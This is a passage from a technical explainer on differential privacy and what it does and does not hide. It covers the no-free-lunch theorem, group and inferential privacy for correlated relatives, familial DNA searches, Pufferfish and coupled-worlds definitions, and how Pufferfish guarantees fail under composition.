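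Their measure of usefulness is the discriminant. A mechanism's discriminant for a number k is at least c if there are k possible datasets, D₁ to Dₖ, and k non-overlapping sets of outputs, S₁ to Sₖ, such that the mechanism's output on each Dᵢ falls in Sᵢ with probability at least c. A high discriminant is easy to achieve, because the k datasets can be as different as one likes. If noise of scale 10 is added to a count of cancer patients, the result will almost always show whether the true count was 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000, so the discriminant for k = 3 is almost exactly 1.

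In the theorem's guessing game, a dataset is drawn at random from a distribution the attacker knows, and the attacker tries to answer a sensitive question about it. The question has k possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/k. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that if the discriminant is above 1 − η, there is some distribution for which an attacker who sees the output guesses correctly with probability above 1 − η.

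The proof uses k datasets that the mechanism's output distinguishes, each with a different answer to the sensitive question. Let the distribution be uniform over these k datasets. Before the release, all k answers are equally likely. After it, the attacker finds the set Sᵢ that contains the output and guesses the answer for Dᵢ. Whichever dataset is the real one, its output falls in the matching set with probability above 1 − η, so the guess is right with probability above 1 − η.

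Kifer and Machanavajjhala illustrate this with a patient, Bob, who has a sensitive trait with possible values numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the population they imagine, if Bob's trait has value j, the database contains j × 10,000 cancer patients. Using ε = 0.1, a hospital publishes a noisy count of 30,007 cancer patients, so Bob's trait must have value 3. The noise would mislead an attacker only if it exceeded about 5,000, which has probability e^(−500) when the noise scale is 10. The release still meets its privacy guarantee, because changing Bob's own record would alter the count by at most 1.

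The theorem extends to people outside the dataset. Kifer and Machanavajjhala ask about a fact contained in the dataset, but their proof doesn't depend on the fact being there. Let the secret be a trait of someone whose record is absent, and let the distribution pair value i of the trait with dataset Dᵢ. The attacker uses the same strategy as before and succeeds just as often. Such a pairing can be natural. Suppose Bob has never been a patient, and an observer knows that a cancer registry covers his home city but not which of three cities it is. If the three have 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 cancer patients, the registry's noisy total identifies where Bob lives.

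The two theorems are more similar than they look. Before reading the friend's hint, an observer regards Maria's blood type as independent of the study. Afterwards, each possible pad corresponds to exactly one blood type, so the observer's beliefs have the same form as the distribution in Kifer and Machanavajjhala's proof. A hint can lead an observer to believe in a strong correlation between a person and a dataset, and so can general knowledge about the world.

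### Free-lunch privacy and its cost

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's definition of free-lunch privacy needs no assumption about the distribution. It requires the inequality from differential privacy to hold for every pair of possible datasets, not just pairs that differ in one record. An output can then multiply anyone's odds on a claim about any person by at most e^ε, whether or not that person is in the data. The probability of an output, given some claim about Maria, is an average over the datasets that might accompany that claim. Since no dataset makes the output more than e^ε times as likely as another does, no two of these averages can differ by more than that factor. The bound still holds when someone has a hint, because a hint changes only the weights in the average.

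Saeidian and colleagues measure leakage by how much an output can improve the chance of correctly guessing any attribute of a record. Differential privacy caps this improvement at a factor of e^ε for every distribution in which the records are independent. Free-lunch privacy extends the same cap to all distributions, including those in which the records are dependent.

This guarantee removes nearly all the information from the release. Suppose there are only two possible datasets, each equally likely. An observer who uses the output as well as possible picks the right one with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is about 52.5% at ε = 0.1. Guessing at random would give 50%. The limit is the same even if none of the 10,000 smokers is ill in one dataset and all of them are ill in the other. With ten equally likely datasets and the same ε, the observer can be right at most 10.9% of the time,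 compared with 10% for a random guess.

In the smoking study, noise of scale 10 was enough to hide one person's effect on the count of sick smokers. Free-lunch privacy has to hide the difference between 0 and 10,000 cases, so the same method needs noise of scale 100,000. Recruiting more people, which restored accuracy under differential privacy, doesn't help here because the noise must grow in proportion to the study. Raising ε doesn't solve the problem either, because a mechanism needs an ε of at least 4.6 for its output to distinguish two datasets 99% of the time, and at that setting an output can multiply the odds about a person by 99.

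### How far the premises hold

Both theorems assume that the release is useful, and Dwork and Naor call usefulness the obstacle. Government statisticians on the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology had run into the same problem with the law. They observed that several US statutes forbade all disclosure, and that reading these literally would stop or drastically reduce the flow of federal statistics. They held that any table reveals something, at least probabilistically, about everyone known to be included in it.

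Saeidian and colleagues question the definition of usefulness in Dwork and Naor's theorem, under which an answer is useful only if a reader who knew the population's full distribution could not predict it. Researchers mostly want to learn the distribution itself. In the table of 13 counts, for example, the pad came from accidents of sampling that no doctor cares about. Saeidian and colleagues propose to treat facts about the population as the legitimate product of a release, and to count a disclosure as a breach only if it reveals details that someone who knew the population could not have guessed. On their account, Terry Gross has not suffered a breach, and neither has a smoker whose insurer raises the premium after reading a study, because a person who knew the true distribution could have drawn the same conclusion without the release.

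This is a coherent proposal about what deserves protection, but it does not reduce what the insurer learns about Maria, because this insurer did not know the true distribution until the study came out. The proposal replaces Dalenius's goal, which remains unachievable, with a narrower one.

One objection to the premise about auxiliary information is that nobody behaves like Maria's friend. Dwork and Naor concede that they have shown only that one, "arguably contrived", adversary exists. The contrivance lets that adversary learn an arbitrary secret with near-certainty. Dalenius's test is much easier to fail because it counts any improvement in accuracy, and an everyday correlation is enough for that. The insurer needed to know only that Maria smokes. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) makes the same point with a woman known to eat a lot of chocolate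 and a database that links chocolate to heart attacks.

The auxiliary information can be whatever people can see, such as a face. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a neural network that Wang and Kosinski trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Even if the network had been trained with differential privacy, anyone who had it could still have applied it to a photograph of a person, whether or not that person was in the study. Someone might also find a way to reuse the model to predict health risks. A person deciding whether to take part would have to foresee every such use, and Dwork and Naor's theorem means that no useful mechanism can rule them all out in advance. Declining would not help much, so Tschantz and colleagues conclude that a truly worried person would have to lobby other people not to participate.

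The third premise, that any distribution is possible, is the least realistic. No known process ties one man's trait to tens of thousands of cancer cases, and a guarantee that excluded such distributions would lose little. But somebody has to decide which distributions to exclude. Kifer and Machanavajjhala accept this, and argue that a guarantee without any assumptions is hardly better than publishing nothing. If the assumptions are wrong, the protection may fail, a risk that differential privacy avoids by guaranteeing less.

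### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem rules out limits on inference under restricted assumptions. One can assume that correlations between people are weak, or specify which distributions the guarantee must cover, as Kifer and Machanavajjhala later did in their Pufferfish framework. *Inferentially-Private Private Information* (2024) considers an even narrower case, where there is one specified secret and the designer knows how it relates to the information to be released.

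Saeidian and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for traits that are hard to guess. They assume that, under the true distribution, no output can improve the chance of guessing any attribute by more than a factor of e^ε. An attribute can be anything correlated with the data, including an outsider's trait. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so if the most likely value of a trait has a probability of 20%, someone who knows the true distribution can guess the trait correctly at most 54% of the time after seeing the output. The trait therefore stays uncertain for this observer. They then show that any trait that stays uncertain for this observer also stays uncertain for every other observer who has not ruled out anything that could actually happen.

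Under such assumptions, some questions can be answered exactly, without added noise. For example, among 200 unrelated people from a population that is between 30% and 70% women, more than 20 are almost certainly women. Confirming this reveals practically nothing about any one person's gender, but it is also of little interest to anyone who already knows the population.

The protection is weaker for traits that are easy to guess. About 92% of people do not have the lung disease, so with ε = 1 an output could still reveal with certainty that Maria does not have it. For observers who do not know the true distribution, Saeidian and colleagues rule out certainty but not large changes in belief. An insurer who has never heard that smoking is linked to the disease could still raise its estimate from 8% to 15% after reading the study.

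## Relatives and groups: when people's data are correlated

Several records in a dataset can contain information about the same person. In a genetic survey, for example, the records of Ada and her son Byron each contain information about both of them. How much an observer can learn about a person then depends on how many records are related and how closely.

### Group privacy

Formally, group privacy is the weaker guarantee that differential privacy gives to several records taken together. If two datasets differ in k records, one can turn the first into the second by changing one record at a time. Each change alters the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so k changes alter it by a factor of at most e^(kε).

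| Records changed | kε when ε = 0.1 | Largest change in an output's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.105 times |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.22 times |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 10 | about 22,000 times |

The guarantee is still fairly strong for two siblings, but a group of a hundred people gets almost no protection, because an output that is nearly certain with their records could have a 1 in 22,000 chance if those records were different.

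This decay is intended. In the smoking study, 1,500 of the 10,000 smokers were ill. If they had all been healthy, the study should have reported a different result, and a guarantee that made both results about equally likely would have hidden the link between smoking and the disease. Free-lunch privacy protects groups of every size, so it leaves almost nothing to learn.

A data holder who wants to protect groups can divide ε by the group size, an approach that *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) calls naive. To give families of five a joint guarantee of 0.1, the researchers would set ε at 0.02, which would increase the noise on each count from scale 10 to scale 50. A count of 1,500 would still be useful with that much noise. Giving the same guarantee to groups of 1,000 would take noise of scale 10,000, as large as the total number of smokers.

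### Inferential privacy

Group privacy depends on how many records change, not on how closely they are related. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, measure instead how far an output can move an observer's beliefs about one person. Let xₐ be person a's private data, and let z₁ and z₀ be any two values it could have. A mechanism satisfies ν-inferential privacy for that person (ν is the Greek letter nu) if

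Pr(xₐ = z₁ | output) / Pr(xₐ = z₀ | output) ≤ e^ν × Pr(xₐ = z₁) / Pr(xₐ = z₀)

for every output that could occur. For a yes-or-no trait these ratios are ordinary odds, so no output can multiply or divide the observer's odds by more than e^ν.

Unlike ε, ν depends on the observer's prior beliefs, including beliefs about how people's data are related. Ghosh and Kleinberg represent these beliefs as a probability for every possible dataset. They then ask how large ν could be if we know only a mechanism's ε. A regulator who can require a certain ε but cannot choose the algorithm would face this question.

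If people's records are independent, ν equals ε. This is because learning that one participant has a trait reveals nothing about the others, so the observer compares datasets that differ only in that participant's record.

Suppose the dataset includes identical twins whose entries always match. Either both have the trait or neither does, and those two datasets differ in two records. Differential privacy allows a factor of e^ε for each record, so ν can be as large as 2ε. This limit holds even though the intermediate dataset, in which only one twin has the trait, can never occur, because the guarantee covers that dataset too. For n clones, the limit is nε. With ε = 0.1 and ten clones, an observer's confidence that any one of them has the trait could rise from 50% to 73%.

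Much looser ties can also push ν far above ε. Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, imagine a database in which everyone else's entries occasionally all match the first person's and are otherwise more or less random. A noisy count of zero or below almost certainly means that nobody has the trait, including the first person. They prove that in a large enough database such an output reveals the first entry almost completely, however small ε is. This holds even if the chance of everyone matching is only 1 in n in a database of n people.

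However, such an output can be very rare. If the first person has a 10% chance of lacking the trait and everyone else matches with probability 1 in 1,000, a count of zero or below occurs about once in 20,000 releases. Inferential privacy limits how much even the worst output can reveal, so a large ν does not mean that a typical release reveals much.

### The exact worst case for positive correlations

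Ghosh and Kleinberg's first theorem gives the exact worst case for yes-or-no traits that satisfy a condition called positive affiliation, which means that no two people's data are negatively correlated once everyone else's data are known. In a summary under the same title, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017) argue that the condition suits much biological and social data, because heredity, contagion and friendship between similar people tend to make people alike.

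To give the strongest signal that someone lacks a trait, a mechanism needs an output that becomes less likely with each person who has it. Differential privacy lets each person reduce that output's probability by at most a factor of e^ε, and an ordinary noisy count reaches this limit. If N people have the trait, the published count is zero or below only when the noise is −N or lower, which has probability ½e^(−εN). Each additional person with the trait divides that probability by exactly e^ε.

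The theorem establishes that no other differentially private mechanism can do worse. The largest possible change in the odds is

e^ν = (average of e^(−εN) if the person lacks the trait) / (average of e^(−εN) if the person has it)

or the corresponding figure with "has" and "lacks" exchanged and N counting the people without the trait, whichever is larger.

Suppose a sister and brother each have a 50% chance of having a trait, and there is a 60% chance that both have it or both lack it. Both take part in a release with ε = 0.5. Let N be the number of them who have the trait. If the sister lacks it, N is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, so the average of e^(−εN) is 0.843. If she has it, N is 2 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, so the average is 0.463. The output can therefore change the odds that she has the trait by a factor of up to 0.843/0.463 = 1.82. The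 limit would be 1.65 if the siblings' data were independent and 2.72 if they always matched.

The worst case isn't contrived, since a noisy count is one of the most common private mechanisms. The theorem means that a limit calculated for a noisy count holds for any other mechanism with the same ε, including a trained model. But Ghosh and Kleinberg leave open how to extend their results to the looser definition with δ, which developers use when they train models with Gaussian noise.

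Data can fail to be positively affiliated even when no two people's data are negatively correlated. In one of Ghosh and Kleinberg's examples, the other participants form separate groups, and each group contains an odd number of people with the trait if Athena has it and an even number if she does not. Suppose there are 100 groups of three. Any two people's data are then independent. With ε = 0.1, a noisy count of everyone with the trait can change the odds that Athena has it by a factor of at most 1.35.

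A mechanism could instead count the groups with odd totals and add 1 to that count if Athena has the trait. Changing one record changes this figure by at most 1, so the same noise satisfies the same guarantee. But the true figure is 101 if Athena has the trait and 0 if she doesn't, so the published figure will almost always reveal whether she has it.

### Limiting leakage by limiting influence

The second theorem doesn't require positive correlations or yes-or-no traits, but it does require people to have little influence on one another, meaning that one person's data reveals little about another's. Suppose an observer knows everyone's data except Anna's. Ben's influence on Anna is how much the probability that Anna has a particular trait could change if Ben's entry were different and all the others stayed the same.

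Ghosh and Kleinberg write Ben's influence on Anna as γ (gamma), defined by

e^(2γ) = largest ratio between the probabilities of Anna's data before and after a change in Ben's entry

For the brother and sister who match with probability 0.6, changing the brother's entry moves the sister's probability of having the trait between 0.4 and 0.6. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so γ is half the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.20.

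Influence can also pass through other people, as when a grandmother's genes are evidence about a mother's and the mother's are evidence about a child's. The theorem arranges all the pairwise influences in a matrix, Γ, whose entry in row i and column j is person j's influence on person i. Multiplying Γ by itself gives the influences that pass through one intermediary, multiplying again gives those that pass through two, and so on. Adding them all up gives a matrix Φ:

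Φ = I + Γ + Γ² + Γ³ + …

The identity matrix I stands for each person's own data. The sum is finite if the spectral norm of Γ, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any list of numbers, is below 1. The theorem then states that

νᵢ ≤ 2 × (φᵢ₁ε₁ + φᵢ₂ε₂ + … + φᵢₙεₙ)

where εⱼ is the privacy parameter for person j's record and φᵢⱼ is j's total influence on i.

If everyone has the same ε and the direct influences on each person add up to at most t, with t below 1, the bound simplifies to 2ε/(1 − t). It is 4ε when t is 0.5 and 20ε when t is 0.9. The bound is somewhat loose, because it gives 2ε for independent records, where the true figure is ε.

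### Sharp transitions

As t approaches 1, the bound grows without limit, and Ghosh and Kleinberg show that actual leakage can do the same. They explain this with an analogy from the physics of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms stand for relatives with correlated data and an outside magnetic field stands for the output of a private mechanism. Atoms in a magnet tend to line up with their neighbours. If that tendency is weak, a faint outside field tilts them only slightly, but if it is strong enough, the same field can line up the whole magnet.

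In their main example, the dataset contains Zeus and all his descendants, and each child matches its parent on some trait with probability p. If everyone has at most two children, the critical value of p is 0.75. At p = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, their formula limits the change in anyone's odds to a factor of about 1.07. At p = 0.8, it allows a factor of about 18 for some members of a sufficiently large tree, and no positive ε, however small, lowers that factor.

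The threshold arises because each generation can double the number of descendants while weakening their correlation with Zeus. Each step multiplies the correlation by 2p − 1, which is 0.4 when p is 0.7. With twice as many descendants, each generation then contributes 0.8 times as much as the one before, so distant descendants add little. When p is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.6, and each generation contributes 1.2 times as much as the one before. Many distant relatives together can then reveal more about Zeus than his children do.

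A small change in ε can have a similar effect. Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that there are beliefs for which ν is 0.2 when ε is 0.19 but 20 when ε is 0.2, so the largest change in the odds jumps from a factor of 1.2 to nearly 500 million. Their construction uses a large tree whose neighbouring members match almost perfectly, so it does not describe a real family. Still, without some knowledge of the correlations, a regulator can't assume that a slightly larger ε will weaken privacy only slightly.

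### An outsider with a relative in the data

Ghosh and Kleinberg's bound allows each person a separate ε, so it can also cover an outsider, though they do not apply it that way. The outsider is added to the list of people with an ε of 0, because a mechanism that never reads someone's data cannot respond to a change in it. Any leakage about the outsider must therefore come from the influence of participants.

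Suppose the sister stays out of the release while her brother takes part with ε = 0.5. They still match with probability 0.6, so each has an influence of about 0.203 on the other. His total influence on her, including the smaller terms that pass back and forth between them, is 0.203/(1 − 0.203²), or about 0.211. The bound is

ν ≤ 2 × 0.211 × 0.5 = 0.211

and no output can change the odds about the sister by a factor of more than e^0.211, or about 1.235. An observer who began at 50% could reach at most 55%.

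The true limit is lower still. In randomised response, each participant answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with a fixed probability and falsely otherwise. At ε = 0.5, the brother tells the truth about 62% of the time. He answers "yes" with probability 0.524 if his sister has the trait and 0.476 if she does not, so his answer changes her odds by a factor of about 1.10. The exact theorem for positive correlations, again with her ε set to 0, shows that no mechanism with ε = 0.5 for her brother can change her odds by more. The observer's estimate of the probability that she has the trait could therefore rise from 50% to at most 52.4%.

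Data from more relatives reveals more about the outsider. If each relative matches the outsider with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the factors multiply. Three participating relatives could change the odds by a factor of 1.34, ten by 2.7 and fifty by about 135.

Close ties can violate the condition on influence, but the group privacy property of differential privacy still limits what a release reveals about an outsider when the information has to come from a few records. If k of the outsider's relatives take part, and the observer regards everyone else in the dataset as unrelated to the family, the outsider's trait can be connected to the output only through those k records. The output can then change the odds about the outsider by a factor of at most e^(kε), even if every relative is genetically identical to the outsider.

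### Why the bound fails for learned patterns

Even if Maria, the smoker who stayed out of the study, had no relatives in it, her data are correlated with the participants' data because the insurer doesn't know how common the disease is among smokers. Each participating smoker's diagnosis helps the insurer estimate that rate, and therefore Maria's risk.

Suppose an observer considers every illness rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible. If k out of m people turn out to be ill, the next person is ill with probability (k + 1)/(m + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. Now suppose the observer knows the diagnoses of all but one of n smokers. If none of those n − 1 smokers is ill, the remaining one is ill with probability 1/(n + 1). Changing one of the known diagnoses to "ill" raises that probability to 2/(n + 1).

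The probability has doubled, and no other change to a single entry has a larger effect. So e^(2γ) = 2, and each person's influence on any other is half the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.35. This figure does not depend on n. With three people, the influences on each person add up to 0.69. With four, they add up to 1.04, so the theorem no longer applies.

The same problem arises for better-informed observers, but it takes slightly more people. Suppose the observer has already seen 100 other smokers, 8 of them ill. Learning of one more case raises the remaining person's probability of illness by a factor of at most 10/9, and the influence drops to about 0.05. The total then passes 1 at 20 people, still far fewer than any useful study includes. Only an observer who already knows the exact rate would treat the records as independent.

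The failure of the condition does not by itself prove that anything leaks, but the exact theorem can, because beliefs of this kind satisfy positive affiliation. Suppose the observer begins with every rate equally plausible, and the participants have ε = 0.1. A release can then change the odds about an outsider by a factor of at most about 1.1 with three participants, 8.7 with 100, and about 950 with 10,000. If the outsider took part, each of these figures would be only 1.105 times as large.

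The factor of 950 applies when a noisy count of zero or below convinces the observer that the disease is extremely rare. A more ordinary count, such as about 1,500 out of 10,000, still lowers the observer's probability that the outsider has the disease from 50% to 15%, which changes the odds by a factor of 5.7.

The noise can hide what a brother's record reveals about his sister, because only a few records bear on her. It can fail to hide an unknown population rate, because that rate connects every participant to every outsider and the noise does not grow with the number of participants. In their 2017 summary, Ghosh and Kleinberg likewise expect leakage to stay small when correlations are weak or when each person has only a few strong ones. They add that an observer's uncertainty about a population rate, such as the rate of cancer among smokers, can make ν much greater than ε.

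### What relatives' DNA reveals

Genetic databases provide real examples of both kinds of correlation. Consumer genetics companies read about 700,000 positions in a customer's DNA. They can find the customer's relatives by looking for long stretches of DNA that two people inherited from the same ancestor. Some websites accept genetic files from elsewhere, so someone can search for the relatives of a person who never signed up.

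Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, studied the data of 1.28 million people who had taken such tests. They projected that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. According to Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*, the results suggest that a database of about 3 million people would be enough to identify virtually any American of European descent. An earlier version of the study, *Re-identification of genomic data using long range familial searches* (2018), put the figure at about 5 million, or 2% of that population. Its model predicted that about 70% of searches in a database of that size would find a second cousin or closer relative.

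A match to a third cousin leaves an investigator with about 850 relatives of the matched person to consider. Erlich and colleagues used family-tree records to estimate how much ordinary facts about the person sought shorten that list. Knowing where the person lives to within 100 miles leaves about 369 candidates. Adding their age to within ten years leaves 33, and adding their sex leaves 16 or 17. With an exact year of birth instead of a ten-year range, only one or two remain.

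The FBI used this method in 2018 to find the man known as the Golden State Killer. Investigators uploaded a genetic profile from a crime scene to GEDmatch, a website with about a million profiles, and found a third cousin. Five genealogists then took four months to trace the suspect, and a standard DNA test confirmed his identity. *Comparison of Algorithms for Kinship Inference Using the Verogen ForenSeq® Kintelligence Kit* estimates that identifying someone through a third cousin may involve more than 150 candidates and over 100 hours of investigation.

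GEDmatch does not offer differential privacy, and this kind of search could not work if it did. The search returns the cousin because the cousin's record is in the database. With ε = 0.1, any answer would have to be almost as likely without that record as with it, so the site could not reliably name a match. In this case, protecting participants would also protect their relatives outside the database.

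The same holds for a rare genetic variant that 1 person in 1,000 carries and that a parent with one copy passes on half the time. Someone who learns from the mother's record that she is a carrier can raise their estimate of the probability that her daughter is one from 0.1% to about 50%. The mother's influence on her daughter is about 3.5, so the influence bound does not apply. But if the mother is the only relative in a study with ε = 0.1, group privacy limits the change in the daughter's odds to a factor of 1.105. The actual limit is tighter, and the daughter's probability can rise only from 0.1% to about 0.105%.

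*Inference attacks against differentially private query results from genomic datasets* warns that this protection may weaken when many relatives take part, which is common in genetic research. The usual remedy, according to *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025), is a stricter privacy parameter that accounts for the correlations. *Differential privacy under dependent tuples* (2020) presents a mechanism designed for related participants, which gave up to 50% better privacy than standard methods in tests on several genomic datasets.

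Adjusting a privacy guarantee for family ties does not hide a link between a common genetic variant and a disease, because the evidence for that link comes from thousands of unrelated participants. Anyone who has the genetic data of a person outside the study can use the link to estimate that person's risk of the disease.

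## Privacy definitions that limit inference directly

Differential privacy limits what an observer infers only under extra assumptions about how people's data are related. Some other definitions limit inference directly, using one of two comparisons. Before-and-after definitions compare an observer's beliefs about a person before and after a release. They include inferential privacy, noiseless privacy and a general framework called Pufferfish. With-and-without definitions, such as coupled-worlds privacy, compare an observer's beliefs after the real release with what the observer would believe after a release from data with the person removed.

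### The smoking study under each comparison

Suppose an insurer thinks that the rate of lung disease among smokers is either 1% or 15% and considers the two equally likely. The insurer therefore gives Maria, the smoker who stayed out of the study, an 8% chance of being ill. The study's noisy counts then show that the rate is 15%, which doubles the odds that Maria is ill. If they had shown that it was 1%, the odds would have fallen by a factor of 8.6.

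A before-and-after guarantee for Maria with ε = 0.1 rules out both changes, because it allows a factor of at most 1.105. Under this guarantee, the researchers could not report that smoking is dangerous. Their published results would have to be so vague that the insurer's confidence in either rate could rise from 50% to only about 55%.

A with-and-without guarantee lets them report it, because the counts point to 15% with or without any one person's record.

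Bassily, Groce and colleagues (2013) chose the comparison in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* for this reason. They argue that many studies mainly aim to find such links, and that it is odd to say someone's privacy was violated if the supposed violation happens whether or not that person takes part. They object that Pufferfish counts a finding about smoking as a violation of everyone's privacy, including people whose data the researchers never used. Anyone who wants to protect Maria would see covering those people as the purpose of a before-and-after definition.

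In coupled-worlds privacy, the data holder specifies what information to protect and what to scrub from the data. A mechanism satisfies the definition if a simulator given only the data left after scrubbing can produce outputs with nearly the same probabilities as the mechanism, whatever the protected information is. If the holder scrubs one person's record and requires this to hold for every possible distribution of the data, the definition becomes differential privacy.

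The framework is more flexible than differential privacy in two ways. The holder can consider only realistic distributions, and then uncertainty about other people's records may hide a person without added noise. Bassily and colleagues prove that an exact total can qualify if the records are independent and each could take any value in a known range. The holder can also scrub more than one record. If several schools supply data, for example, scrubbing a pupil's whole school ensures that the release reveals little more about that pupil than it would have without the school's data.

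### The Pufferfish definition

*Pufferfish*, by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, leaves three choices to an expert in the data's field. The first is a set of secrets, which are statements such as "Bob has cancer". The second is a set of pairs of secrets that an observer should not be able to tell apart. The two statements in a pair cannot both be true, but both can be false. The third is a set of priors, which are probability distributions over possible datasets. Each prior represents what one kind of observer might believe.

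A mechanism M satisfies Pufferfish privacy if

Pr[M(Data) = ω | sᵢ, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) = ω | sⱼ, θ]

for every output ω, every listed pair of secrets sᵢ and sⱼ in either order, and every prior θ that gives both secrets some probability. Unlike in differential privacy, the data are random here as well as the mechanism. By Bayes' rule, no output can change the odds between the two secrets by more than a factor of e^ε for any observer who holds one of the listed priors.

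The pairs can specify precisely what a release must hide. If the list pairs "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" but does not pair "Bob is healthy" with "Bob is ill", a release may reveal that Bob is ill but not which of the two diseases he has.

The choice of priors determines how demanding the guarantee is. If every prior is allowed, almost nothing can be learned from the output, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that the guarantee is equivalent to differential privacy, with the same ε, when the allowed priors are exactly those in which people's records are independent. If the allowed priors include even one with correlated records, some differentially private mechanisms exceed the limit.

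An insurer who is certain that the smokers' rate is 1% has an independent prior, and so does one who is certain that it is 15%. The counts would not change either one's estimate for Maria, because each is already certain of the rate. The insurer who is undecided about smoking has a prior that is an equal mix of those two. This mixed prior is not independent, and the undecided insurer learns a great deal from the counts. A Pufferfish guarantee can therefore hold for two priors and fail for a mixture of them. Bassily and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with coupled-worlds privacy.

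*Noiseless Database Privacy* (Bhaskar, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2011) proposes a similar guarantee for exact answers, called noiseless privacy. It requires an answer to be nearly as likely whatever the value of a person's entry, given an assumed distribution for the data and a stated limit on what else the observer knows. Suppose each participant independently has a 50% chance of having a trait, and a hospital publishes whether the number of participants with the trait is odd or even. The answer is equally likely to be odd or even whatever Anna's entry is, so the hospital achieves ε = 0 without adding noise. Differential privacy rules out this release at any ε, because an observer who knew everyone else's entry could work out Anna's.

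### Writing an outsider's secret into Pufferfish

The original definition concerns facts about a dataset, but the inequality also works for a fact about someone who is not in the dataset. *Multi-user Pufferfish Privacy* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the secret as a separate variable, statistically related to the data. For Maria, the pair of secrets would be "Maria is ill" and "Maria is well", and each prior would be a joint distribution over her health and the study's data.

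The data holder would then need to know the probability of each possible count if Maria is ill and if she is well. Ding and colleagues use these probabilities to set the amount of noise. They match the two distributions of the count as closely as possible, find the largest gap between matched values, and divide that gap by ε to get the scale of the Laplace noise.

For a woman whose brother is her only relative in the study, the largest gap is 1, because her trait is informative about only one record. Noise of scale 10 is then enough for ε = 0.1, the same as under differential privacy. For Maria and the undecided insurer, the expected number of cases is 100 at one rate and 1,500 at the other, so the gap is about 1,400 and the rule requires noise of scale 14,000. By direct calculation, about 7,000 would be enough, but either amount would hide a count of 1,500.

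The data holder must also do this for every kind of observer worth protecting against. In Maria's case, that means describing how uncertain insurers are about the effect of smoking before the study measures it.

### Attribute privacy

Some data holders want to hide a fact about the dataset as a whole. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) uses Pufferfish to define two guarantees for this purpose. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, differential privacy protects rows, while attribute privacy protects columns.

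Dataset attribute privacy hides a property of the records in a dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, even if the rate in the general population is public. Distributional attribute privacy hides a property of the population the records came from. A company might want this if the make-up of its target market would reveal its marketing strategy. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) extends the distributional version to more kinds of properties and requires the data holder to model only the sensitive ones.

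Protecting a statistic about a whole column of data is different from protecting one person's record. If a hospital published one patient's full record, it would expose that patient but reveal very little about the share of its patients with a disease. A differentially private count would give that share accurately while hiding each patient's contribution.

Hiding the hospital's own share would not help an outsider if the population rate were public. Distributional attribute privacy could help Maria if the protected property were the disease rate among smokers. Her health is related to the study's data only through that rate, so a limit of e^ε on what an output reveals about the rate also limits what it reveals about her. But this protection would again hide the link between smoking and disease.

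Hogan, Chator and colleagues (2025), in *Making Sense of Private Advertising*, find the same conflict in online advertising. Suppose a meal-kit company shows two advertisements, one with a toddler and one without. Whichever performs better indicates whether the audience tends to have young children, and the company can apply that conclusion to individual members. Hogan and colleagues prove that any advertising system that is even minimally useful must reveal some information of this kind, even if it reports only differentially private results. Adding noise only increases the number of people an advertiser needs to reach to learn the same thing.

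### A guarantee that fails on the second run

Differentially private releases have a combined ε no greater than the sum of their separate ones. Before-and-after guarantees do not ensure this. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs a mechanism that reveals nothing about a secret when run once but exposes the whole dataset after a few runs, sometimes only two.

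Suppose a dataset records whether Anna, Ben and Carl are ill, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the secret is whether Anna is ill. The mechanism publishes the real dataset and a decoy, which it draws at random from the four datasets in which Anna's entry is the opposite of her real one. It always puts the dataset in which she is ill on the left, whether that is the real one or the decoy.

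| Run | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna ill, Ben well, Carl ill | Anna well, Ben ill, Carl ill |
| 2 | Anna ill, Ben well, Carl ill | Anna well, Ben well, Carl well |

After the first run, an observer cannot tell which side is real. Whichever side is real, the mechanism had a one in four chance of choosing this decoy for the other side. The odds that Anna is ill therefore do not change, and the mechanism satisfies Pufferfish with ε = 0.

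The second run uses the same real dataset but draws a new decoy. Only the right side has changed, so the left side is real, and the observer now knows everyone's entry. The second decoy has a one in four chance of matching the first, in which case the observer needs another run. Exposing the data takes 2.3 runs on average, but with thousands of possible decoys, two runs are almost always enough.

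Protecting Ben's and Carl's entries as well does not solve the problem. In another construction, each person's entry is the result of a fair coin toss. Half the time, the mechanism publishes whether Ben's entry matches Anna's and whether Carl's does. The rest of the time, it publishes whether the number of ill people is odd or even. Neither answer alone reveals anything about any one person, but together they reveal all three entries, because the matches leave only two possible datasets, one with an odd number of ill people and one with an even number. Getting both answers takes three runs on average. Bai and colleagues also show that adding more priors close to the original one does not prevent such failures.

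Bhaskar and colleagues had already warned that two carefully chosen questions can destroy noiseless privacy. They propose replacing a substantial part of the data between questions, as happens in an annual salary survey when staff join and leave. Coupled-worlds guarantees do not combine automatically either, but Bassily and colleagues prove that they combine if each release stays private for an observer who has also seen the other release or a simulated version of it.

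### Why composition leads back to differential privacy

Bai and colleagues then ask what a set of Pufferfish mechanisms must satisfy for their ε values to add up. They also require the guarantee to survive post-processing. The conditions that pass both tests have the form

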